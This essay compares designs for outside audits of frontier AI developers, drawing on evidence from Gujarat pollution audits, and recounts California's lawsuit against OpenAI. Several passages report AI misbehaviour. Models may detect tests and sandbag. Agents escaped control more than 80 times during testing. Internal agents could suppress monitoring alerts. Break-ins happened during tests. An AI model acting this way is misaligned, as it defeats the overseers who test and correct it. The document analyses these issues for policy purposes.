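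In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for compulsory tests for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published that month would require developers to use external evaluators and disclose the results. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further and proposed placing evaluators inside laboratories and letting the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

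An evaluator who works inside a laboratory can look for records instead of waiting for the company to select them, which would have helped METR at OpenAI. But an evaluator who works beside the same staff for years may become reluctant to criticise them, so it would matter a great deal who appoints the evaluators, who pays them and whether anyone checks their conclusions.

Amodei's critics doubt that a leading developer should design its own oversight. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, asked whether the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Anthropic may well benefit from rules that its smaller competitors find harder to meet, but the rules could still catch false claims.

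### Reviews and audits that a developer would commission

Homewood and colleagues describe three increasingly ambitious ways a developer could voluntarily hire someone to check whether it is following its safety framework. In the minimalist version, a Big Four accounting firm reads documents that describe how the company is supposed to work, such as organisation charts, and the company then announces that a review took place. This would add very little, because a company could make the same announcement after failing the review.

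The more ambitious version is annual and adds an AI evaluation firm, staff interviews and internal reports. The company publishes the overall result. In the comprehensive version, accountants and subject experts also examine the company's technical systems. The company publishes a summary and delays certain development or release decisions until it complies in key areas. By 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning some kind of compliance review.

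*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes that auditors judge a company's security, internal use of AI and decision-making as well as its compliance. It defines four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks testing a model and mostly take the company's word for everything else. At level 2, they spend months examining internal records, interviewing staff and repeating a sample of the company's own evaluations. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but a company could still hide something deliberately. Level 3 gives auditors several years of access and the authority to examine anything. Level 4 adds surprise inspections and several independently selected teams to catch active deception.

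*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading developers. It estimates that level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and that the higher levels might be ready during 2027 if investment began quickly. Those estimates assume the development of new technology, such as tamper-evident logs of everything a company's computers do. But simple surprise checks can start without it. In Gujarat, engineering colleges carried them out with ordinary measuring equipment.

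The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, is more cautious. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to internal ones, to use "where appropriate". Assessors can check whether a developer's tests support its conclusions, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Supplying expertise is useful but isn't really a check, because a biologist who helps design a company's test for dangerous knowledge has not verified that the company ran it properly.

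The forum also acknowledges that a safeguard may not work in practice the way documents describe. Reviewers who read only documents could therefore have approved OpenAI's monitoring of its agents without noticing that the company wasn't running it on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### The designs side by side

The table compares these arrangements with the Gujarat experiment, which has the best evidence behind it.

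| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Access | Who re-tests the checker's work | What is published | Cost of a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developer, if it uses one | No set rule | Decided by the developer | Nobody | Summary of risk assessments and outsiders' role | Developer: up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act | Developer, though a state office can examine records | Developers help fund the state's work | Records kept for the state | Nobody | As in California | Developer: $1 million, later up to $3 million |
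| EU AI Act | Commission | Commission | Models | No set rule | No set rule | Developer: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| US voluntary testing | Government | Not public | Models, up to 30 days before release | Not public | Very little | Not public |
| Compliance review, comprehensive version | Developer | Developer | Documents, staff and technical systems | Nobody | Summary report | No set penalty |
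| Frontier AI audit, level 2 | Developer, with limits on shopping around | Developer, until someone finds an alternative | Internal records, staff and some model internals | A proposed "auditor of auditors" | Summary or redacted report | Auditor: possible loss of accreditation |
| Frontier Model Forum assessment | Developer | Not settled | Minimum necessary | Nobody | No set rule | No set penalty |
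| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Plant visits | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nothing; reports went to the regulator | Auditor: lower pay, possible loss of certificate |

The AI proposals give outside checkers much more access than the auditors in Gujarat had, but do less to make them independent. The access those auditors had did not keep them honest while the plants they audited could replace them.

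Gujarat's randomised experiment strongly supports changing who chooses and pays the auditor, but only as part of a package of changes. New York could create a central pool to pay auditors by extending its charge on developers to cover auditors' fees.

The same package also provides evidence for re-testing auditors' work, with tentative signs that these back-checks helped on their own. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of US companies. The PCAOB's findings show that auditors need checking, but they are weaker evidence that inspections improve audits, given the doubts about the latest results.

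The Norwegian experiment, in which visiting officials found violations at far more importers than self-audits did, is part of the case for having any outside check. It is strong evidence that self-assessment misses violations, at least in that setting. The studies of small US companies suggest that private auditors bring a more modest gain at a considerable cost.

There is weaker evidence for publishing a developer's figure beside the outside checker's. Indian banks' bad-loan reports became more accurate after the Reserve Bank of India required this, but the rule covered all the banks at once and followed a large clean-up, so it may not have caused the improvement. The evidence for leniency toward developers that report their own violations is also weak, since the EPA's offer of reduced penalties mostly attracted reports of paperwork violations.

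### What random re-tests could achieve

Suppose a developer makes 50 claims a year about its safeguards, such as "the monitor was running during every cybersecurity test". A regulator draws lots and re-tests 20% of the claims without warning. If one claim is false, the regulator exposes it 20% of the time. If five are false, the chance of exposing at least one is

$$1-(1-0.2)^5 = 67\%.$$

With ten false claims, the chance of detection is 89%. Re-tests therefore usually catch a developer that is careless about many claims, but often miss one that misrepresents only the most important claim.

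The regulator can deal with this by always re-testing the most important claims, such as the conclusion that a model falls just below a dangerous threshold, and re-testing a random sample of the rest. The Frontier Model Forum likewise notes that assessors usually repeat tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Some random selection is still necessary, because otherwise the developer could predict which claims nobody would check.

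The calculation assumes that a re-test always exposes a false claim. If a re-test does so only 70% of the time, the chance of catching at least one of five false claims falls to 53%. If the false claims share a cause, such as a faulty logging system that misleads both the developer and the regulator, the re-tests could miss all of them.

A 20% chance of exposure deters little if the penalty is small. California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million, so a false claim would cost a developer at most $200,000 on average, which is trivial compared with the revenue from releasing a model a week earlier. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or $120 million on average at the same rate of exposure. Damage to the developer's reputation might deter it more than California's fine would.

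Random re-tests would also start to show how often developers' claims are false, which nobody can estimate even roughly now. If the regulator re-tests 10 claims and finds one false, the best estimate is that 10% are false, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it finds 5 false claims in 50 re-tests across five developers, the plausible range narrows to between about 3% and 22%, which is still imprecise.

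### How far the comparison holds

Someone who re-measures chimney gas in Gujarat knows the legal limit and how to take the reading. The Frontier Model Forum says AI has no technical standards for evaluating dangerous capabilities, so different assessors' results are hard to compare. Developers' commitments can also be too vague to check. Homewood and colleagues cite, for example, an early framework in which OpenAI described its risk thresholds as "speculative".

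They suggest translating each framework into a list of specific controls before the review starts, much as the European bank review set a common definition of bad loans before anyone read the files. A reviewer can also begin with matters of fact, such as whether a test took place before the release and who approved the result. Harder judgements, such as whether the test was good enough, could wait for better standards.

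Gallagher warns that auditors will achieve little if the standards are weak. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the thin framework it wrote for California's law, SB 53, would probably find that it complied. Gallagher points to accounting, where an independent body overseen by the SEC writes the rules for companies. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's flexibility is a strength, because AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. Both could be right if technical experts outside the developers wrote the standards and could revise them quickly. The AI policy experts Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version of this, in which governments set the goals and license competing private bodies to work out the methods.

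Few organisations are qualified to do the checking. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four as having plenty of experience with compliance reviews but little knowledge of frontier AI, while evaluation firms such as METR know frontier AI well but have little experience with compliance reviews. The two could work together, but if a team were chosen at random, developers could guess who would check them much more easily with three or four suitable teams than with dozens. A small auditor might also depend on one developer for most of its income, which would make it harder to report problems.

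There are too few AI developers for an experiment like Gujarat's, which compared hundreds of plants. A regulator could randomise which claims it re-tests instead of which companies it audits. With so few developers, a regulator can also examine all of them every year, which few environmental agencies can do with factories.

An audit can also go out of date quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a change to a model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so it recommends that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. AI is easier to re-test than smoke in one respect, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model and its settings for a second evaluator to test months later. The results will still vary somewhat, because a model may answer the same question differently each time.

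Models may behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen's software did, though an AI developer may not have intended this or even know about it. A surprise visit would not help if the model detected the test. Level 2 auditors would look for "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test than it could, partly by examining the model's internal workings. Reviewers can also read records of ordinary use, where there is no staged test to detect. Neither method is reliable enough to rule the problem out.

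When a company restates its accounts, outsiders can learn that its financial controls were weak. There is also no equivalent for the worst AI failures that would show which developers had weak safeguards. A developer whose safeguards had a 1% chance each year of allowing a catastrophe would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. Less serious failures are more common and can partly take the place of restatements, if developers record them and someone outside the company can see the full list.

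### Secrecy, cost and delay

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, because a careless reviewer who exposed a model's weights could create the kind of danger the review was meant to prevent. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case they describe, an insider at Amazon Web Services discovered a flaw during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's customer data.

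Companies can reduce this risk by making reviewers work on site, recording every file they open and giving each person access to only part of the material. Reviewers rarely need the model weights to find out whether a test took place. But if the developer decides what counts as the "minimum necessary" access, it can limit what the reviewer finds. An outside body could settle disputes over access, or the reviewer could at least publish a list of refused requests.

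The cost of a full review is harder to estimate because so few developers have commissioned one. Besides paying fees, a developer would need its engineers and lawyers to answer questions and prepare documents. At small US companies, audits of financial controls may have cost more than they were worth. Cost is a weaker objection for AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the only ones that SB 53 requires to publish frameworks. A much smaller company could reasonably start with a narrower review.

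Delay matters more to a developer whose competitors might release a model first. A yearly review of the company's practices doesn't have to delay any particular release, and an evaluator can test a stored model after its release. But a review that ends after the release, as METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report did, can't prevent harm from it. The delay would be shorter if reviewers checked the few claims on which a release depends before it, and the rest later. If every leading developer had to undergo the same checks, none would fall behind the others, although foreign competitors might still gain.

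Employees may also tell reviewers less than they know. Homewood and colleagues note that a review could create legal trouble for a company by showing that it knew about a danger and did nothing. Similarly, US companies that disclosed weak controls fared worse after a restatement. Private interviews and whistleblower protection may help, but the company would still have a reason to avoid a written record.

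### Enforcement so far

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the existing version by releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An outside watchdog can spot a missing assessment, but it would have much more trouble spotting errors in a published one.

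California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation that month and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it monitored its tests. Its caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Under those older laws, the state doesn't have to show that a developer broke its published framework or that an incident met SB 53's narrow definition.

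OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This resembles the gaps between Indian banks' reports and the RBI's findings, except that both numbers come from OpenAI, so they measure how much it kept from the public, not how much it failed to detect. Some of the unpublished incidents may have been minor, but this is hard to judge because, Bonta alleges, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

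OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), it said that every major laboratory faces the same problem and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, although courts can count violations in other ways. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, and these demands could matter far more than the penalties.

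The lawsuit may also affect how candid other developers are. Boone reports that Bonta used OpenAI's own publications against it, including its disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. A company should not escape responsibility for an attack by publishing a report on it. But if prosecutors draw heavily on voluntary reports and rarely uncover anything companies have hidden, developers will learn to publish less. A lower penalty for self-reporting might offset this, but SB 53 does not provide one.

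The European Commission may be about to create a similar problem. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Both companies had disclosed break-ins during their tests. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's exemption for research prevents the Commission from investigating such tests. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model that a developer sells but not the tests in which the break-ins happened.
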